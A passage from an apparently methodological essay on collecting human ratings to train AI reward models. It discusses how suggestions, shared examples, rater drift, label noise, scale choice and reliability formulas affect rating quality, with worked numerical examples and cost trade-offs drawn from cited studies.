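One objection to these interventions is that they change the preference the developer wants to measure. A rater who would naturally favour good decisions may favour quick gains after training. The data would then fit the algorithm better but represent the rater's own preferences less accurately.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions change only how people express their preferences, not what people value. The argument works for their game because the participants had learned a fixed scoring system. A person can know that coins are worth one point and still answer different questions when judging a clip. The researchers could also check the results against the true scoring, and most of the interventions produced reward models that matched it better.

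The reply is less convincing for chatbot answers, which have no fixed scoring system to check ratings against. If raters form some preferences on the spot, the question may help create them. For example, a flattering answer might win if raters are asked which answer the user would enjoy more, but lose if they are asked which would leave the user better off. These questions measure different things, so a developer can't choose between them based on which gives more consistent ratings.

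Plain wording such as "Which do you prefer?" doesn't avoid the problem, because each rater must still decide whether to judge immediate results or good decisions, and raters may decide differently. Training raters to follow a rule seems reasonable when the developer can state openly what the ratings should measure and why, but it is harder to defend when the only reason for the rule is that it suits the algorithm. In either case, the developer should have some untrained raters judge the same items, to see which outputs win or lose because of the training.

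### Suggested labels

A machine can also propose a label for the rater to accept, change or reject. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with suggested segments. Suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 seconds to 146. Agreement between people rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

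Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that the suggestions did not bias people, because labels from both conditions matched the consensus about equally well (0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without). But the consensus for each video came from six people, three of whom had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions had biased those three, they would have biased the consensus too. A fairer test would compare the assisted labels with a consensus of only the three people who had not seen the suggestions.

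Machine suggestions have had mixed results for text. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier studies in which suggestions saved up to 70% of the time on simple language tasks. One of those studies found that suggestions biased people who labelled parts of speech, while another found no clear bias for names of people and places. A study of medical records found no change in agreement or time.

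Schulz and colleagues had experts mark the reasoning steps in students' written diagnoses, and gave some of them suggestions from a model that was only moderately accurate. For texts about school pupils, two experts with suggestions had an average alpha of 0.76 over four rounds, compared with 0.70 for two experts without them. The pairs had been almost equal beforehand. Suggestions made little difference for medical texts, except in one round, when an unassisted expert's labels differed sharply from everyone else's.

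The study also provides rare evidence on intra-rater consistency, because each expert labelled 50 texts a second time without being told. The alphas between the two sets of labels were 0.64 to 0.79 for experts with suggestions and 0.70 to 0.80 for those without, so suggestions did not make individuals noticeably more consistent. The experts with suggestions had first labelled some of these texts before the suggestions began, so a large bias towards the suggestions would have lowered their consistency. The alphas are therefore also mild evidence against such a bias.

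### Why shared suggestions inflate agreement

When raters have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement is weak evidence of quality because they may have copied the same mistake, as can happen with a shared reference answer. Suppose raters answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time on their own. They then see a suggestion that is correct 70% of the time, and each rater accepts it without checking in half of all cases.

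When the suggestion is right, a rater is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. When it is wrong, this falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Over all items, the results are:

| | No suggestion | Shared suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is correct | 80% | 75% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 73% |
| Majority of five is correct | 94% | 79% |

Agreement goes up even though every rater becomes less accurate. The majority answer loses the most accuracy, because the raters now tend to be wrong about the same items. Consistency on a retest can also go up while accuracy falls if raters see the same suggestion both times.

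Comparing raters who saw the suggestion with raters who didn't gives a better test. In the example, these mixed pairs agree only 65% of the time, less often than two unassisted raters do. If suggestions instead helped raters reach 90% accuracy independently, mixed pairs would agree 74% of the time. Suggestions that reduce real errors should therefore increase agreement between assisted and unassisted raters, as well as among assisted raters.

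The gain in the school texts looks doubtful by this test. Alpha between assisted and unassisted experts averaged 0.69 over the four rounds, about the same as between the two unassisted experts. The assisted experts agreed more with each other, but not with their unassisted colleagues. Schulz and colleagues compared both groups' labels with the machine's and concluded that there was no noteworthy bias. With only two people in each group, the pattern could also reflect habits that the assisted pair happened to share.

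Machine suggestions can still be worth using. They can save time, and they improve accuracy if they are usually right and raters check them. But developers need evidence of quality other than agreement among raters who saw the suggestions.

### Predicted scores

A predicted score can influence raters who never consciously accept it, because they can move their own scores part of the way towards it. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Adomavicius and colleagues found that a recommender system's predicted ratings shifted people's own ratings towards them, as Cosley and colleagues had found earlier. These people were rating items by personal taste. Raters who follow detailed criteria may be influenced less, but their scores for a vague quality such as helpfulness can still shift a lot.

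A simple model shows the effect:

final score = own score + w × (predicted score − own score)

Here w is the fraction of the way that a rater's score moves toward the interface's prediction. Suppose two raters would score an answer 3 and 5 on their own, the interface predicts 6, and w is 0.3. Their final scores will be 3.9 and 5.3. The gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, which looks like better agreement, while their average rises from 4 to 4.6.

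The danger is greater when the prediction comes from the reward model that will learn from the ratings. If the model overrates a kind of answer by one point, the new ratings for such answers will be about 0.3 points too high, and training on them will preserve part of the mistake. Testing the model against these ratings will also understate its error as 0.7 points instead of one. Kompatscher and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving predicted rewards out of their chart. It shows where the reward models disagree, so raters can see where their judgement is most useful without being told what to choose.

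Developers who show suggestions or predictions should hide them on a random share of each rater's items. The difference between the two sets of ratings shows how strongly raters are influenced. Developers can also plant a few wrong suggestions to estimate how often raters accept them without checking. Suppose raters make a certain mistake on 10% of items by themselves, but on 40% when the suggestion contains it. If c is the share of suggestions they accept without checking, then c + (1 − c) × 0.1 = 0.4, so c is about a third.

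## Do more consistent ratings train better models?

Developers usually want consistent ratings because they expect them to produce a better model. Whether they do depends on the kind of error in the ratings. A reward model learns from thousands of ratings, so errors in different directions largely cancel out, but it learns any error that all raters share.

### Random error and shared drift

Suppose n raters score the same answers. Each makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of s, and their standards have all drifted by the same amount. Their average score is then:

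average score = true quality + shared drift + random error of about s/√n

Adding raters shrinks only the last term. If s is one point, the average of 25 raters has a random error of about 0.2 points and the average of 100 about 0.1, but the drift stays the same.

Now suppose a model's true quality rises from 3 to 5 during training. As raters get used to better answers, their standards rise by 1.5 points:

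| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 5 |
| Shared drift | 0 | −1.5 |
| Average score | 3 | 3.5 |

The average score rises by only 0.5 points, however many raters the developer adds. A large panel would measure this wrong figure very precisely.

A reward model trained on both batches would also learn to rank some answers in the wrong order. For example, an early answer that deserves a 4 gets a 4, while a late answer that deserves a 5 gets a 3.5. The reward model may then penalise whatever distinguishes the late answers from the early ones.

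To measure the drift, the developer can mix some early answers into the last batch. If answers that used to average 3 now average 1.5, raters have become 1.5 points stricter, and the developer can add 1.5 to the late scores. Having raters compare early and late answers side by side also avoids the problem. If raters drift in different directions, averaging their scores cancels some of the drift.

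### How much noise a reward model can absorb

Random mistakes in pairwise comparisons make a preference look weaker without reversing it. If raters would choose output 1 with probability p, but record the wrong choice in a share e of cases, then:

observed share for output 1 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. The reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, but output 1 still has the higher reward. The developer needs more labels to detect the weaker preference. For two outputs of similar quality, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when 20% of choices are wrong and 9 when a third are.

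In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this by swapping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping about 16% halved the model's average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%. Accuracy is therefore a poor warning sign of noisy labels, because it measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

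Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers, and with 50% swapped it was no better than a random pick. The noisy models' own scores still kept rising as the number of answers increased. The original labels also contained errors, since 50 people Wu recruited agreed with them only 56% of the time. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra noise, as scored by a model that had learned any errors in the original labels.

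How much labeling mistakes matter also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu found that reversing the labels of the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is worrying because raters are least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in each group, while raters who can't decide would be wrong only about half the time. The result therefore better shows what a shared bias would do, such as always choosing the longer of two similar answers, than what random error would do.

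Other experiments suggest that reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the training labels with random ones, which would be equivalent to swapping 25% of them if there were only two possible labels. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, with the smallest drop on safety questions and larger drops on difficult chats and reasoning. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the same scaling trend held when 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong, although the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

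Some of what researchers call noise is systematic. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices contradicted the programmed reward in 55% and 60% of cases in two datasets of simulated robot hands, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Unless the datasets are very small, the raters probably favoured something the programmed reward doesn't include, such as smooth movement. Adding raters who share that preference would only make the contradiction clearer.

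Errors also average out only when training combines feedback from many similar cases. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied a form of training that checks a model's answers against stored solutions, and found no harmless level of error. Performance dropped measurably even when only 20–30% of the stored solutions were wrong. This is likely in part because a wrong solution gives the same wrong feedback every time the problem comes up, and there is no reward model to combine that feedback with feedback on similar problems.

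Some researchers try to correct rating errors during training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so a correction should not assume the same error rate for every item. *CleanRM* (2026) makes a similar point and uses a small set of trusted labels to guide the reward model. It then matters who provides those labels, because a panel with a shared bias would pass that bias on to the model.

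### Training on the pairs that people agree on

Keeping only the labels that raters agree on might seem an easy way to get more consistent data. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this with a simulated robot that learned to stand, walk and run. For each task, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority choice became the label. The researchers dropped 27 pairs that most people couldn't judge. They then trained robots on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs or the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. In the table, 1 means that a robot did as well as one trained on the task's true reward:

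| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

High-agreement pairs did better than random ones only for running, and that difference was within one standard deviation. They probably helped so little because people agree most when one clip is obviously better, and a reward model trained only on such pairs learns little about finer differences. Low-agreement pairs did worst, so difficult pairs are not enough by themselves either.

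Better rating interfaces might still help despite this result. Filtering changes which pairs the model learns from, whereas a better interface would make the labels for the same pairs more reliable. In this case, the labels were already reliable because each one combined 50 votes. Even if each person had only a 60% chance of choosing the better clip, a majority of 50 would be right about 90% of the time. A project that collects one vote per pair has much more random error to remove.

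Metcalf and colleagues also compared people with a perfectly consistent computer labeller, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward. After one round of feedback on identical clips, the robots trained by people did better on all three tasks (for example, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking). The researchers suggest that people's feedback helped more because it included ties, which the computer never recorded. By the end of the full training run, agreement between people had risen from a kappa of about 0.1 to a high of 0.45, but the robots trained by the computer were ahead, at 0.96 against 0.61 for standing and 0.91 against 0.80 for walking.

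### Different screens, different models

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, provide the most direct evidence that a rating interface affects the trained model. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets in every version. The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each version and tested all the models on labels from all five. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy for tweets with and without the label:

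| Version | Tweets marked offensive | Tweets marked hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
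| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen needs the fewest clicks, but it produced the fewest labels of both kinds and the least accurate model for offensive language. This doesn't prove that its labels were worse, because most of the test labels came from the other four versions, and a model trained on unusual but correct labels would also score lower. Models did not do better when tested on labels from their own version.

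Training seems to have removed some of the random error in the labels. For hate speech, alpha was 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels from different versions and 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions. The remaining disagreement may not all come from the screens, because each version had different raters. To measure the effect of the screen alone, Kern and colleagues would also have needed two groups of raters who used the same version.

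AI training projects are better off keeping the same rating screen throughout. If a new screen makes raters 7 percentage points more likely to call an answer harmful, collecting more ratings won't remove the shift, because every rater shares it.

### Rating items again

Recommender systems offer evidence that repeat ratings can improve a trained system. *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011) describes a method in which people rate an item again and the two scores are compared. If the scores are too far apart, the method deletes the rating. Otherwise it keeps the score closer to the middle of the scale. For example, if the scores can differ by at most one point on a five-point scale, the method keeps the 4 for a film rated 5 and then 4, and deletes the rating for a film rated 5 and then 2.

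Amatriain and colleagues report that this cleaning made standard recommendation algorithms significantly more accurate. It helped most when people re-rated items they had given extreme scores, even though their middling scores were less consistent. Extreme scores have more influence on what the system recommends, so errors in them do more harm. According to the abstract of an earlier ACM RecSys paper on the method, a repeat rating can be worth more than a rating of a new item.

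The rules for combining the two scores may suit AI training less well. Deleting items with conflicting scores removes the difficult cases, and the robot experiment suggests that a model needs some of these. Keeping the milder score lowers the scores of good answers and raises those of bad ones. Averaging the two scores would avoid most of this bias, and the developer could give uncertain items less weight instead of deleting them.

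### A learning method that accepts private scales

Instead of making raters more alike, a developer can use a learning method that needs less from their scores. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose one called R4. Unlike White and colleagues' rating method, R4 needs no boundaries between rating classes and relies only on their order. Each training step works as follows:

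1. R4 picks one clip at random from each class that the rater used.
2. The reward model predicts a total reward for each clip.
3. R4 ranks the clips by predicted reward, starting from 0 for the lowest.
4. It compares each clip's rank with its rating and adjusts the reward model to reduce the difference.

The measure of error, or loss, is:

loss = average of (predicted rank − rating class)²

Suppose a rater gave three clips the ratings 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and it would be zero if the order were right. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives the training process no direction for small improvements. R4 therefore uses a smoothed version of the ranks.

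Because only the order matters, raters can choose their own scales. In one study, eight people rated clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both. They decided how many classes to use, and could skip clips or add a new class, such as −1 for a clip worse than any they had seen. They used between 4 and 12 classes. R4 produced better robots than White and colleagues' method did from the same 100 ratings per person for each robot. The hopping robot's average final reward was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the other method.

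Participants rated their workload at 2.05 out of 7, where 1 is low, though the first three people did not take this survey. Nobody tried a fixed scale or pairwise comparisons, so the figure doesn't show that private scales are easier.

Kharyal and colleagues trained separate reward models for each participant, so R4 never combined a strict rater's 3 with a lenient rater's 3. A developer with many raters could use clips from only one rater in each training step, so that a single reward model learns from how each rater orders the clips without mixing their scales, but the study did not test this. Rare classes could also be a problem. Some participants put only one clip in a class, and since R4 picks a clip from every class, that clip appears in every step, where one careless rating could have a large influence.

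R4 tolerated random errors well in a simulation. The researchers moved a random share of ratings up or down by one class. With 80% of the ratings moved, R4 did about as well as the older method with 10% moved. This was a single task, and the errors were small and equally likely in both directions. The mathematics explains why such errors do little harm:

expected loss = (predicted rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

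Changing the reward model can't reduce the variance in a clip's ratings, so training moves the clip's predicted rank towards their average. R4 learns the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, even if individual ratings are often wrong.

Shared drift violates this condition. In the earlier example, a late answer that deserves a 5 averages 3.5, below an early answer that deserves and gets a 4. R4 would learn this reversed order too. Being able to add classes helps a rater who runs out of room at the end of the scale, but it doesn't update old ratings when the rater's standard changes. Kharyal and colleagues mention changing standards as a reason for flexible classes, but their simulated ratings came from the true reward, so they did not test drift.

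### Giving reliable raters more weight

Another approach gives some raters more influence than others. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, introduced the EffiARA method, which calculates:

reliability = λ × agreement with oneself + (1 − λ) × average agreement with others

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The method rescales the results so that they average 1, then multiplies each label's training loss by its rater's reliability, so a mistake on a more reliable rater's label adds more to the loss.

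Six students labelled whether posts on the social network X repeated false claims about the war in Ukraine, and relabelled some of them two weeks later. The most self-consistent student (1.157) agreed least with the others (0.891), while the student who agreed most with the others (1.119) was the least self-consistent (0.824). With λ at 0.5, these differences largely cancelled out, and every student's weight was within about 4% of the average.

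Such similar weights could hardly change the training much, yet the reported gains are sizeable. Weighting raised one model's F1 score (1 is perfect detection) from 0.691 to 0.740 when the labels kept the students' uncertainty, but lowered it from 0.699 to 0.677 with ordinary labels. A second model's best result was not significantly better than its ordinary baseline (p = 0.675). Scores also varied by 0.05 or more between many of the test rounds, so chance may explain part of the gain.

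The test may also have favoured agreement, because it included only posts that two fairly confident students had labelled the same way. Learning a minority's view could not raise a model's score on it.

Developers can also use reliability scores to replace raters. Cook and colleagues describe a project on Chinese news in which replacing one low-scoring rater with a high-scoring one raised average alpha from 0.396 to 0.465. But removing the rater who disagrees most will nearly always raise agreement, whether that rater was careless or saw something the others missed. Low self-consistency is a safer reason to exclude someone, because a rater with an unusual but settled view can still give the same scores when retested.

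### Disagreement as information

Many researchers argue that disagreement among raters contains information a model should learn from, as well as error to remove. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, a single "correct" label hides that split.

A soft label can keep this information by recording a probability instead of a firm choice. In the study of false claims, the students rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A "false claim" label given with full confidence became a probability of 1, and one given with a confidence of 3 became 0.75. When two students labelled the same post, Cook and colleagues averaged their probabilities, weighted by reliability.

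Soft labels made the models' confidence more accurate but did not improve their decisions. Without weighting in the loss, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.151 to 0.071 for one model and from 0.116 to 0.093 for the other. F1 scores fell by less than 0.01.

The argument is strongest when a model has to serve people who want different things. Suppose that 60% of users like blunt feedback on their writing and 40% like gentle feedback. The two groups would score three possible answers as follows:

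| Answer | Blunt group (60%) | Gentle group (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If raters represent both groups and score honestly, the balanced answer has the highest average. Now suppose the interface shows every rater a blunt answer as an example of a 10, and they all adopt that standard. Agreement improves until it is perfect, but the model serves people worse because the reward model learns to prefer blunt answers, which 40% of users score 0.

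Simple pairwise comparisons can have the same effect even when the interface doesn't influence raters. The Bradley-Terry model ranks the blunt answer higher than the balanced one because 60% of raters prefer it. The model cannot account for the minority disliking the blunt answer far more than the majority dislikes the balanced one. Scores keep this information, as long as a 7 means about the same to both groups.

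Some disagreement also comes from error rather than a difference of opinion, such as when someone overlooks a false statement in an answer. Cook and colleagues warn that learning from human uncertainty can make a model worse if some of that uncertainty is due to rater error.

Repeat ratings can help separate lasting views from random errors, as Abercrombie and colleagues proposed. But raters can also differ consistently because some misunderstood the instructions, so asking them for their reasons is worthwhile.

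This suggests using different interfaces for different qualities. For factual accuracy, shared reference examples and clear rules make sense, because raters should reach the same answer. For tone or level of detail, the interface should help each rater be more self-consistent without pushing them all towards one taste. A rater's own examples suit this better than shared ones. The developer should also store each person's ratings separately, because an average can't show whether everyone found an answer mediocre or half loved it and half hated it.

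## How much rater time and effort is consistency worth?

A developer with a fixed budget can choose a slower interface that gives more consistent ratings or a faster one that leaves time for more ratings of each answer. The two can produce equally reliable averages. The better choice depends on how much more consistent the slower ratings are and how much longer they take.

### Steadier ratings or more of them

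The formula used earlier for the average of several raters is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

reliability of k averaged ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose the reliability of a single rating, r, is 0.5 with the quick interface and 0.6 with the slower one. Three quick ratings have a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and two slower ones have 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. The slower interface therefore saves rater time if it adds less than 50% to the time per rating. If a quick rating takes 60 seconds, three take 180, so each of the two slower ratings would have to take less than 90.

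The break-even point is the same whatever reliability the developer wants, because averaging k ratings always multiplies r / (1 − r) by k:

break-even time ratio = [r of slower / (1 − r of slower)] / [r of quick / (1 − r of quick)]

The same gain of 0.1 is worth different amounts of time at different starting points:

| Reliability, quick interface | Reliability, slower interface | Extra time worth paying for |
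|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 125% |

In this calculation, r is how reliably one rater's score measures the whole panel's view. An aid that only makes each rater more self-consistent may therefore be worth less than it seems. Suppose the true differences between answers and each rater's error both have a variance of 1. If all of that error is random, halving it raises r from 0.5 to 0.67, which is worth twice the time per rating. If half of it comes from lasting differences in opinion between raters, halving the random part raises r only to 0.57, which is worth 33% more time.

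A project that collects only one rating per answer can't collect fewer per answer, so to save time it would have to rate fewer answers. The break-even ratio is still a rough guide because a reward model combines ratings of similar answers, but in this case the quick interface also lets the project cover more kinds of answer.

### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated. *How many days are needed?* applies the same model to activity trackers and states the assumption explicitly. Each measurement is a true value plus a random deviation, and the deviations are uncorrelated. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants* uses the formula to predict the reliability of one, two and three raters. In its version, adding raters reduces only random error and the effect of differences between raters.

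Shared examples or suggestions can break this assumption. Suppose again that true differences and each rater's error both have a variance of 1, but a quarter of the error now comes from a suggestion that every rater sees. The single-rater ICC rises from 0.5 to 0.625 because the shared error looks like a real difference between answers. The formula then predicts a reliability of 0.83 for three raters, but true quality accounts for only 67% of the variance in their average, compared with 75% if the same amount of error were independent. Adding raters could not raise that share above 80%. A developer who trusted the ICC would think the suggestion was worth 67% more time, even though it made the average worse.

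Santhanam and colleagues showed some of their crowdworkers a reference reply, which made sessions 20% longer when there were two questions per screen. If the panels with and without the reference were the same size, the rise in the ICC for coherence would be worth 94% more time. It would be worth much less if it came largely from workers rewarding replies that resembled the reference.

Textbooks often add the stricter condition that the parts of a test must be interchangeable. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2024) proves that this isn't necessary for long tests if the questions come at random from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated. For short tests that measure several qualities, however, the formula can overestimate the improvement. By analogy, it may also overestimate the improvement from using two or three raters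 who each care about a different aspect of an answer.

### How long each kind of scale takes

Sparling and Sen, in *Rating* (2011), timed people as they rated films and the helpfulness of product reviews. The 348 participants gave 12,847 ratings with four kinds of scale. The table shows the average number of seconds per item:

| Scale | Films | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Like" button only | 3.1 | 13.6 |
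| Thumbs up or down | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| Five stars | 4.1 | 16.4 |
| 100-point slider | 5.1 | 17.1 |

The slider took 31% longer than thumbs for films but only 10% longer for reviews. People remembered the films but had to read the reviews, and reading took most of the time. Raters also have to read AI answers. A 400-word answer takes about 96 seconds at 250 words a minute, so the slider's extra 1.6 seconds would add less than 2%. These figures slightly understate the extra time fine scales take, because the researchers divided the time by the number of items shown, and people skipped more items with the slider.

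The same reasoning applies to other aids. At 96 seconds per answer, a 50% allowance gives a rater 48 seconds, enough to read several short notes on earlier answers but not to reread one of those answers in full.

Raters' speed also changed with practice and with the score they gave. The average time per item fell from 12.5 seconds on the first page to 8.4 on the fourth, so a short pilot may overstate how long raters will take with an unfamiliar interface in a long project. Reviews rated three stars took about 2.5 seconds longer than those rated one star. People seemed to read faster once they could tell that a review was very good or very bad. A fixed payment per item therefore gives raters the least per minute for middling items, which need the most thought.

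Sparling and Sen also tried to measure mental effort. A button in the corner of the screen slowly turned red, and participants had to click it when they noticed. Slower clicks would suggest that rating took more of their attention. Participants clicked fastest when rating with the "like" button, but the other three scales did not differ reliably. Satisfaction with the scales differed more clearly. Out of five, participants gave the five-star scale 4.17, thumbs 3.48 and the slider 2.56.

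### Preference bits per second

A fine scale takes longer but can record more. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, proposed a way to weigh one against the other, called preference bits per second. It works in three steps:

1. People rate a set of items, then rate the same items again some time later.
2. The researcher calculates how much the first rating reveals about the second. This quantity, called mutual information, is measured in bits.
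3. The researcher multiplies the bits per rating by the number of ratings per second.

The formula for the second step is:

bits per rating = sum over all x and y of P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x, y) is the share of items that people rated x the first time and y the second, while P(x) and P(y) are the overall shares of ratings x and y. Suppose people use thumbs up and thumbs down equally often. If they always repeat their choice, each rating contains 1 bit of information. If they repeat it 90% of the time, it contains 0.53 bits, and at 80% it contains 0.28. If they repeat it half the time, as they would by choosing at random, it contains none.

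Kluver and colleagues applied this to repeat film ratings from Cosley and colleagues' study. A rating contained 0.423 bits on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale. They combined these figures with Sparling and Sen's rating times and estimated 0.108 bits per second for the two-point scale and 0.188 for the ten-point scale. The ten-point scale yielded about 74% more information in the same time, even though each rating took longer. The six-point scale had about as many bits per rating as the ten-point scale, so most of the benefit came from having more than two options.

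The ten-point scale's advantage would probably be larger for long chatbot answers. If reading adds 96 seconds to every rating, a rating takes about 100 seconds on either scale, and the ten-point scale yields about 92% more bits per second. This is an inference from film ratings, and raters may be less consistent when they score unfamiliar text.

The bits-per-second figures are rough even for films. They combine two experiments with different participants, and Sparling and Sen did not test a ten-point scale, so the time of about 4.3 seconds for that scale must be an estimate. In 2012, Kluver and colleagues said nobody had yet run the direct test of assigning people to different interfaces and having each person rate the same films twice.

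Kluver and colleagues also found that a recommender's predictions were less informative to users when based on thumbs up or down than when based on finer ratings. But *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) describes a mathematical model in which fewer options sometimes give a smaller error.

Preference bits assume that the person's preference stays the same between the two ratings and that the first rating doesn't otherwise influence the second. Drift in the preference usually lowers the result, while memory of the first rating raises it. Like other measures of consistency, preference bits don't show whether the ratings are valid.

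### Measuring workload

Time doesn't show how hard people found the work. The usual tool for this is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it between 2006 and 2024. After finishing a task, people rate six aspects of it: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version they also see all 15 possible pairs of these aspects and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an aspect becomes its weight:

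workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which can change the result considerably. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), people answered a question about a chart and then filled in either the full or the short version of the questionnaire. In the group that completed the full version, the average workload was 65 out of 100 with weights and 52 without. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the short one, and people found it more frustrating. Only 20 people completed the study, so these figures are rough. People need to choose the weights only once for each type of task, so the extra time matters little in a long project.

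A single total can also hide important changes. Suppose showing raters their earlier scores lowers mental demand from 70 to 50 because they have less to remember, but raises effort from 40 to 60 because they take more care. The plain average stays the same, so developers should also look at the six ratings separately.

It is also unclear what the questionnaire measures. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. They also compared NASA-TLX with a newer questionnaire on a typical computer task, and found little evidence that the two measured the same thing or that either could detect the differences that matter to interface researchers. Similar NASA-TLX scores for two rating interfaces are therefore weak evidence that the interfaces are equally demanding. Recording breaks, speed and how many raters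 leave the project would also help.

### The costs of one annotation project

Published budgets for rating projects rarely separate preparation from rating. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Trainee clinicians judged chatbot responses to people seeking mental-health support, for a benchmark that measures whether the responses encourage users to think for themselves or to depend on the AI.

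| Phase | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calibration and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 |
| Reviewer onboarding and reliability workshops | 15 | $1,500 |
| Main annotation | 163 | $6,528 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 |

Preparation took 25% of the hours and 38% of the money. The main phase produced 4,924 judgements of 4,100 responses, at about two minutes and $1.33 each. Most responses therefore had only one reviewer, and the project relied more on preparation than on averaging scores from several reviewers.

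The $4,000 spent on preparation could have bought about 3,000 more judgements, or 61% more. By the break-even rule, preparation was the better investment if it raised a single reviewer's reliability from, say, 0.50 to at least 0.62. However, the reviewers could not have worked without a manual, so it is fairer to judge only the $1,500 spent on onboarding and workshops. That money would have bought 23% more judgements, so the break-even point is a rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

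The published results don't settle whether the workshops achieved this. After a calibration workshop, the six reviewers who stayed on the project matched the experts' answers 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points more often. A seventh reviewer got worse, and Badawi and colleagues excluded that person. The study had no control group, so practice or easier items in the second round could explain some of the gain.

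### When extra support is likely to pay

Extra support is most likely to be worthwhile when suitable raters are scarce. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that researchers can train more students to judge children's behaviour, but can't add raters if the raters have to be the child's parents. Similarly, if a developer can find only three specialists to judge answers about a rare disease, the only way to improve the average is to improve their ratings. With a large crowd, extra ratings are cheap and independent errors average out, so a quick interface is often the better choice. This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't hold for errors that the whole crowd shares.

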